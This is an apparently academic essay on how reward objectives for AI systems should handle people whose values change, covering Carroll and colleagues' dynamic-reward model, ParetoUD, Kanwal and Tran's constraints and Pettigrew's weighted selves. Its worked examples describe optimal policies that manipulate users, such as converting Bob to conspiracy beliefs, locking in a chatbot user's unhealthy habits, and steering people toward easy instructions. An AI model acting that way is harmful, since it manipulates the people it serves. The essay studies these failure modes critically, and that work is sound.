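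Different preferences depend on different facts, so a designer may need something other than a Markov reward. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* compares what 17 ways of stating an objective can express. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies, including randomised ones, that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs.

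The comparison lets a designer choose a new reward for each environment, so it can't show the limitation that modal tasks reveal, which appears only when the same reward must work in several environments.

History utilities are among the 17, and they can express exactly the same rankings as a Markov reward whose total then passes through an arbitrary function. The proof chooses rewards that give every history a different total, so the function can identify the history and assign it any number. In the four-path example, we can give 0 for "reflect", 1 for "coerce", 0 for "keep" and 2 for "undo":

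| History | Total | Utility assigned by the function |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect, keep | 0 | 10 |
| Coerce, keep | 1 | 2 |
| Reflect, undo | 2 | 6 |
| Coerce, undo | 3 | 5 |

This works for any history utility, but it makes optimisation harder. The value of "keep" now depends on the total so far, so an agent has to remember that total to choose well, and the total is another form of record of the past.

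Other formalisms lose different information. A long-run average reward ignores any finite period, so a single episode of coercion would not change it. In linear temporal logic, each history either satisfies or violates a rule such as "never coerce anyone". In a deterministic environment, such a rule can't strictly rank even three deterministic policies, and this example has four. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) develops a learning method for long-run averages and for logical rules about infinite histories, using reward machines whose transitions may be random.

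*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) instead replaces the sum of rewards with other summaries that an agent can update one step at a time. A person's lowest monthly self-determination score qualifies, but the median doesn't, because it can't be computed in a single pass with fixed memory. These methods make more objectives practical to optimise, but the objectives still concern only the actual history.

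Avoiding influence, as Carroll and colleagues define it, requires more than any history utility can provide. Consider the assistant that tosses a coin to decide whether to encourage or discourage people. Under any history utility, its expected utility is the average of those for always encouraging and always discouraging, so it can't rank above both. Yet it has no influence by their definition, and the other two policies do. So no history utility ranks every policy without influence above every policy with it. (A Markov reward can make inaction the best policy by penalising every action, but then it also penalises harmless help.)

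*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar limit for thresholds. Suppose the aim is for some history to happen with a probability of at least one half, with no preference for anything higher. No history utility can express this aim, because if it assigns that history a higher value than the alternatives, making the history more likely always raises expected utility.

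An objective can avoid both limits by scoring the whole distribution over histories. In a fixed environment, the distribution under inaction is fixed, so we can score each policy by how far its distribution differs from that one. The paper proves that such objectives are exactly as expressive as arbitrary functions of several expected rewards, but its construction uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state. With the 20 augmented states and four actions from the earlier example, that is 20 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 rewards.

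Even the whole distribution over histories can leave out what the agent would have done in situations that never arise. Suppose the staff at Marta's retreat are the agent, and nobody there ever asks to leave. A policy of locking the gate on anyone who asks then produces the same histories, with the same probabilities, as a policy of letting them go. Someone who objects to the first policy even though the staff never have to carry it out needs an objective that scores the policy itself.

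Some preferences can't be reduced to a score. For example, someone might want as little influence as possible and consider people's satisfaction only to break ties. Randomised policies can allow a continuous range of degrees of influence, and each degree would need its own interval of scores to reflect differences in satisfaction. The number line can't contain that many separate intervals, so the designer would have to specify the ranking of policies directly.

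| Preference | What the objective must depend on | Can one history utility express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reflected changes, undo coerced ones | The history | Yes |
| Keep a change only if the person could have left, in one known environment | The history, including the gate if it varies | Yes |
| The same, with one objective for several environments | The history and the transition function | No |
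| Leave people's values to develop as they would have | The probabilities of all histories | No |
| Never be prepared to lock anyone in, even if nobody asks | The policy | No |

The paper doesn't measure how hard each kind of objective is to optimise, but it suggests that the most expressive ones are probably impractical in general. Learning such preferences from people is also a problem, because many existing methods assume that the result will be a Markov reward. Some of them ask people to compare recorded histories. That can't work for Lena and Marta, because the recordings of their two years would show the same events and wouldn't show which gate would have opened.

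## Which self judges a change in values

Somebody has to supply the utilities 10, 6, 2 and 5. Tomas might well have supplied them before he met the group, with 2 for keeping a coerced change and 5 for undoing it. If we ask him today, he may sincerely give 10 for keeping his devotion and 0 for losing it. A designer can record how he changed, whether he could have left and what would have happened otherwise, and still not know whether to use the earlier numbers or the later ones.

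### A reward function for each self

Carroll and colleagues built their model around this problem. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process consists of:

- external states s
- cognitive states θ
- actions a
- the probabilities of the next s and θ, given the present ones and the action
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ

Each θ scores every possible step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. A person can therefore have a view today about how others should treat them after a change. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ that some policy could bring about.

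In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. His two selves score the actions like this:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the system to always show it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

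One compromise is to have Bob score each step by the values he has at that step, then add up the scores. The first showing scores −100 because natural Bob judges it, and each later showing scores 100 because influenced Bob does. Over H steps, always showing the content scores −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200, and never showing it scores 10H.

| Steps | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
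| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Once the horizon exceeds two steps, the best policy converts Bob and keeps him converted, because natural Bob's objection counts once while influenced Bob's approval counts at every later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for deterministic cases with two selves and an irreversible change. If the new self's average reward is higher than the best average the old self could get without the change, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change.

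Shortening the horizon protects Bob, but it doesn't work in every case. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the reader's trust only later.

### Eight choices of judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose scores they use. The last column covers the case where Bob starts with his natural values and the horizon is longer than two steps.

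| Objective | Whose scores count | What the best policy does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Converts him |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for every step | Converts him |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for every step | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone |
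| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the policy may not influence how θ develops | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person at each step, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self that some policy could produce, each with a veto | Leaves him alone |

**Real-time reward** is the sum in the previous table. It is based on the idea that whoever lives through a moment should judge it, but it assumes that different selves' scores are comparable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions let us choose the zero and the unit of each self's scale freely, so we could write influenced Bob's scores as −10 and 10 without changing his preferences. Always showing the content would then earn 10H − 110, which is less than 10H at every horizon. The verdict on Bob therefore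 depends on a choice of scale that his preferences don't determine.

Influencing a person can earn more real-time reward than inaction even when both selves would rather the system did nothing. In another of the paper's examples, the first self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the second scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50. Influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because it replaces a self who gives low scores with one who gives high scores. Someone who thinks the second self really is happier might welcome this. Carroll and colleagues would rather respect the judgement that both selves share.

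Natural Bob could object more strongly, with a penalty that grows with the horizon, but influenced Bob could raise his scores in response, and then natural Bob could raise his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this escalation to strategic voting, and nothing in the model stops it.

**Initial reward** judges everything by the values the person has at the start. This protects natural Bob, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first meets him, the best policy keeps him one and converts him again if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants at the outset, when he endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot then encourages those habits, though he would have come to question them.

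Initial reward can also lead a system to change the person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he hates it. By the initial self's scores, the system does better if it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though his later self loses 10 points per step. Parfit drew attention to desires like this one, which don't depend on their own persistence: the young man wants to be a poet whether or not he will still want it later. His later self therefore can't dismiss the old ambition as a mistake about what he would enjoy, and the young man can't rule out his future misery as a reason to drop the plan.

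Natural shifts reward and myopic reward also push the would-be poet into poetry. Five objectives leave Bob alone, but only two of them, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, also leave the would-be poet alone. They do so by recommending inaction in both cases.

**Final reward** lets the person at the end judge the whole history, which is appealing because people usually know more later on. But the system can choose who that person will be, so a system maximizing this objective converts Bob even when there is only one step. The converted Bob gives that step a reward of 100, while the unconverted Bob would have given inaction 10.

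The appeal to knowledge also covers only some changes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) separates learning from changes that come from drift, a voluntary decision or a transformation of the person. We can treat the later preferences as better informed only if the change came from learning. Ines learned a great deal from her reading, but probably no fact in those books settled whether devotion matters more than a career. Her later self may therefore have no better claim to judge that question than her earlier one.

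**ParetoUD** avoids choosing a judge. The name combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if every self expects it to be at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ

Among these policies, ParetoUD selects one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A future Taylor who cooks would prefer cooking, and one who teaches would prefer teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. ParetoUD recommends encouraging either career. It never compares one self's utilities with another's, so rescaling them doesn't affect its recommendation.

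The drawback is that any self can block an improvement. Natural Bob vetoes conspiracy content, which seems right. But when someone considers undoing what the group did to Tomas, and inaction means leaving him as he is, his present self vetoes the help. Selves who don't exist yet also have vetoes, provided some policy could produce them. If a person is easier to manipulate, more possible selves have to agree, so fewer improvements are approved.

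### Including θ in the state

Carroll and colleagues argue that we can't avoid choosing which self judges by putting θ in the state and writing one reward function that depends on it. If θ at each step should score that step, we have chosen real-time reward, with the results for Bob described above. Otherwise, we still have to say how the reward should depend on θ.

Bob's case makes this easy to check. With his current θ in the state, a Markov reward needs four numbers:

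| Current self | Action | Real-time reward | Natural Bob always judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Do nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Natural | Show content | −100 | −100 |
| Influenced | Do nothing | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | Show content | 100 | −100 |

Both columns are Markov rewards on the same states. One favours converting Bob when the horizon is long, and the other never favours it. The states give us no basis for choosing between them. The theorem that turns any history utility into a Markov reward doesn't help either, because it starts from a utility that someone has already chosen.

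Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same problem in assistants whose reward depends on the current instruction. If such an assistant maximises its total reward across instructions, it has an incentive to steer people towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. They suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences, so that it ranks two histories only if they contain the same instructions at the same times.

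We could treat selves in the same way. The system would try to serve natural Bob well if he stays natural, and influenced Bob well if he becomes influenced, but it would not rank one sequence of selves above the other. It would have no reliable tendency to convert him, but it would also have no reason to help Tomas recover his old values, since that changes the sequence of selves too. Because these preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, no reward function of any kind can represent them.

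### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues use a second story to argue against the idea that a good enough rule could work out who the right judge is in each case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. A nudge leaves her energised, while inaction leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores inaction at 10 and a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores inaction at −100 and a nudge at 100, and wants nudges even for times when she will be too tired to want them.

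Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects. Yet many people think the system should leave Bob alone and at least consider nudging Diana, because her energised self seems to represent her better. If both reactions are right, no general rule based only on the mathematics can handle both cases correctly, since a rule that protects natural Bob also leaves Diana on the couch.

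Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on how much the model leaves out. Someone could object that the states or rewards should include whatever makes the cases different. They reply that designers will rarely manage to include everything relevant, especially in open-ended settings such as social media, where a system can influence people in many ways at once.

We could, for example, add the kind of process to the model, recording that the system misleads Bob but openly encourages Diana, and subtract a penalty for misleading people. The two cases would then no longer be mathematically identical, but whether the penalty makes converting Bob worse than leaving him alone depends on its form. If we subtract 1,000 once, converting Bob still earns more real-time reward when the horizon is 14 steps or more. If we subtract 90 for every misleading step, converting him earns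 100H − 200 − 90H = 10H − 200, which is always less than the 10H from leaving him alone.

Recording the process wouldn't explain every difference in our reactions, though. If Bob and Diana each received one clearly labelled video a day, which they could switch off whenever they liked, many people would still object to what happens to Bob, because he ends up believing things that are false. They might also object if the trainer got Diana off the couch by inventing a warning from her doctor, even though exercise is good for her. Our verdicts on these two cases depend on both the method and the truth of what the person comes to believe. For Ines and Tomas, who end up with the same values, the method matters more.

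### Scoring the change itself

A person might want to judge how they change as well as what happens to them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't let people do this directly, because its reward functions score states and actions. Bob can object to conspiracy content, but he can't directly score the change from one reward function to another. They suggest that letting people score such changes might capture legitimacy and autonomy more clearly. It would also let the model represent the preferences about preference change that Franklin and colleagues describe.

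They don't write down such a term, so what follows is only an illustration. Let j be the self who judges, and m the method by which θ changes to θ′:

score by j = R_j(s, a, s′) + C_j(θ, m, θ′)

The first term is the ordinary reward, and C_j is what j thinks of the change.

Suppose Ines, while she still puts her career first, scores a later life with career values at 10 and a devout one at 4, and serious reflection is equally likely to lead to either. Without C, reflection is worth (10 + 4)/2 = 7 to her and refusing to reflect is worth 10, so an assistant that followed these scores would hide the books to keep her from reflecting. Now suppose she adds 5 points to either life if she reaches it through reflection. Reflection is then worth 12, so she prefers it to refusing, even though it may make her devout.

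She may still not accept the conclusion. Once she is devout, her earlier self's scores are 10 for undoing the change and 4 for keeping it. To protect the change, C has to penalise undoing it, say by 8 points, which lowers its score to 2. But the same penalty then applies to undoing what the group did to Tomas, because in both cases θ is devotion, the method is "undo" and θ′ is the old career values. C therefore needs a record of how the person became devout, for the same reason that an ordinary reward needed one.

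With that record, we still have to choose j. Before Tomas met the group, he might have scored an episode of coercion at −20. After the first episode, he may think that fear was just what he needed, and score further episodes at 5. If each self scores the coercion it undergoes, the total is −20 + 5 = −15 after two episodes, 0 after five, and positive after six. This is Bob's problem again, except that the group has changed Tomas's view of coercion as well as religion.

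We could judge every change in Tomas's values by the values he held at the start. If the start is before he met the group, every later episode is judged by the values he held then. But if an assistant first meets him afterwards, the standard is the values the group gave him, and the assistant will keep approving of coercion even if he later changes his mind.

Fixing the standard can also go wrong when nobody has manipulated the person. A young gymnast may believe that humiliation is a normal part of good coaching, then decide twenty years later, after much thought, that it was abuse. A standard fixed in her childhood would hold her to the view she had then. We could add another term to score changes in C, but somebody would have to judge those changes too.

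Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who anticipates this problem. He will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade with age. He signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her. If he later loses his ideals, he wants her to regard him as no longer the man she made the promise to. The promise binds her whether wealth corrupts him or he discovers that the gift would ruin the peasants. He could have asked her to refuse unless he changed his mind for good reasons, but then she would have to decide which reasons are good, perhaps while her husband is insisting that his are.

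### Constraints on how a person may change

Instead of appointing a judge, we might limit what a system may do to people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over a whole history, subject to limits on how it changes them. They describe preferences as having layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. Their five constraints are:

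| Constraint | What the system has to limit |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers, added up over time |
| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied the person at the end is with the history |
| Bounded influence | The distance between the person's expected preferences and those under a baseline policy, both per step and in total |
| Epistemic integrity | Any expected growth of factual error in beliefs that shape preferences |
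| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of the person's future options when the system is unsure what they want |

Like final reward, the reflective endorsement constraint permits manipulation whose effects last. Dissatisfaction is high if the person, judging by their final preferences, would rather have had some readily available alternative history. Natural Bob passes this test if the system never shows him conspiracy content, and influenced Bob passes if it always does. If the system influences Bob once and then stops, he is natural Bob again by the end and regrets the episode, so the history fails.

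Any protection therefore has to come from the other constraints. Epistemic integrity would protect Bob, since conspiracy theories contain factual errors. It wouldn't protect Tomas if the group changed only what he cares about, because Kanwal and Tran apply it to factual error and exclude moral disagreement.

Inner coherence might even favour what happened to Tomas. Suppose Ines's doubts produce a conflict of 0.5 a year for six years, a total of 3, while the group gets Tomas past his doubts in one year, with a total of 0.9. A limit of 2 would then permit his history but not hers. Kanwal and Tran mean to limit the conflict that a system causes, but their formula adds up all conflict, whatever its cause. An assistant that lends someone challenging books also causes some conflict.

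Bounded influence limits large or rapid changes. But the formula compares average preferences, so it registers no influence when an app tosses a coin and pushes a moderate reader to one political extreme or the other. Carroll and colleagues' definition compares whole probability distributions, so it would count this as influence. The choice of baseline also matters. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparison with no intervention is a poor guide when a person's current path already involves serious harm, as with addiction.

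The formulas for conflict, influence and factual error don't include how someone changed, so they can't distinguish a gentle teacher from a cruel one if both produce the same beliefs and preferences at the same speed. Among the four constraints that have formulas, the method can matter only through reflective endorsement, because the person may look back at the end and object to it. Coercion therefore counts against a change only if the person's later self objects, and the coercer has had more chance to shape that self than any earlier one.

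Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their constraints are the only reasonable ones, and they leave open the limits, the baseline and most of the measurements. They criticise ParetoUD for being so cautious that it would often recommend inaction. Their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is slightly too strong, because inaction is always unambiguously desirable but not always Pareto efficient, and ParetoUD rules it out in Taylor's case. Their broader complaint is fair, since ParetoUD doesn't help Bob, Diana or the would-be poet.

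### Giving every self a share

Perhaps all of a person's selves should judge a change in values, rather than any single one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) considers decisions that may change the values by which one would judge them, such as whether to become a parent. Pettigrew proposes that the person deciding should think of themselves as a group made up of their past, present and future selves. The person should then decide using their current beliefs about what is likely to happen and a weighted average of all these selves' utilities.

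Pettigrew adds that the outcomes averaged over should specify everything that any of the selves cares about. So if Tomas's earlier self cares how he became devout, the state description has to include that, even if his present self thinks it irrelevant.

The weights then decide the matter. Tomas's earlier self gives 2 for keeping the coerced change and 5 for undoing it, and his present self gives 10 and 0. If the earlier self has weight w, keeping is worth 2w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 8w and undoing is worth 5w. Undoing is better only if w is above 10/13, or about 0.77. (This assumes that the two scales are comparable, which was already doubtful for Bob.)

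Weighting selves by how long they last favors whichever self controls the future. Suppose Tomas held his old values for 15 years and has 45 years left. If he keeps his devotion, the earlier self gets a quarter of the weight, and keeping it scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8. If he goes back, nearly all his years belong to the old values, and going back scores about 5. Keeping the devotion scores higher because it gives 45 years of weight to a self that approves of it.

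An average at least counts the earlier self's values, which final reward doesn't. Pettigrew uses this advantage in a paper on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein pointed out that if the nudge leads to an experience that changes people's values, they may approve only because it changed them. Pettigrew proposes using the average over selves as the test instead. A manipulator then has to outweigh the earlier selves as well as win over the later one, though this isn't hard if w is low enough.

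Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we should treat a person as a collection of selves. Besides the difficulty of choosing weights, they object that this view ignores the practical unity of a life. Unlike a committee of strangers with the same opinions, Ines at forty can keep a promise she made at twenty, regret it, or explain why she was wrong to make it.

### When selves discount the future differently

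Combining the preferences of different selves can require memory even if none of the selves cares about the past. The work-and-play example from Pitis (2023) showed this for two aims with different discount factors, and the same mathematics applies to two selves.

Let V₁ and V₂ be the values that two selves give to the future, with weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. After one step, with V₁′ and V₂′ for the values of what remains, the weighted sum is

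w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = (rewards now) + w₁γ₁V₁′ + w₂γ₂V₂′

A combined agent with fixed weights and its own discount factor γ would instead need the last two terms to be γ(w₁V₁′ + w₂V₂′). If both weights are nonzero, this holds for all possible values only when γ₁ = γ₂ = γ. Otherwise the weights have to change over time according to the discount factors, as they did for work and play. Suppose Ines's career-minded self discounts by 0.8 a year and her devout self by 0.95, and both start with equal weight. After ten years their weights are in the ratio 0.8¹⁰ to 0.95¹⁰, so the devout self has about 5.6 times as much weight.

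Pitis shows that one extra number per self, its accumulated discount, is enough to keep track of these weights. These numbers can be computed from the elapsed time if the discount factors are constant. If the discount factors depend on states and actions, the numbers depend on which states were visited and which actions were taken.

This memory shifts authority towards whichever self is more patient, regardless of how anyone's values changed. If the group teaches Tomas to care mainly about the distant future, his new values will gain weight over the years, even though they came from threats.

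Consistency over time has a further cost. An agent that always carries out its original plan lets the preferences it had at the first moment decide everything afterwards, which economists call a first-period dictatorship. Pitis thinks that people shouldn't have to live by their predecessors' preferences for ever, and proposes "historical discounting" as a compromise. At each step, the weight of aim i becomes

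η × (old weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (the weight that current preferences give it)

With η = 1 the first self stays in charge, and with η = 0 each moment acts on its own preferences. Pitis tested values in between on an agent that gradually comes to prefer occasional play to constant play over ten steps:

| η | Best course | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
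| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first self gets 97% of what it could have had, and the later preferences still eventually take over. The first self discounts the distant future so heavily that it loses little by giving it up.

The rule lets any later preferences take over, however they arose. For someone with a process preference, η could depend on the record. Suppose η is 0.5 per year after a reflected change and 1 after a coerced one, and the discount factors are equal. Three years after Ines's change, her old values have an eighth of their original weight, while Tomas's still have their full weight. She gains the authority to judge by her new values, but he doesn't, however long the group holds on to him.

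This seems better than making either the first or the last self the permanent judge. But someone still has to say which changes count as reflection, and the person's earlier and later selves may disagree about that too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would look outside the person for part of the answer. They want the people affected to negotiate and agree on standards for what a good assistant does, and AI assistants to follow them. In their view, a good assistant doesn't manipulate people, and lets their values grow through acceptable forms of exploration, reflection and choice. A town that distrusts religion might propose a standard under which Ines's years of reading count as indoctrination. As a party to the agreement, she might have accepted that standard at twenty.
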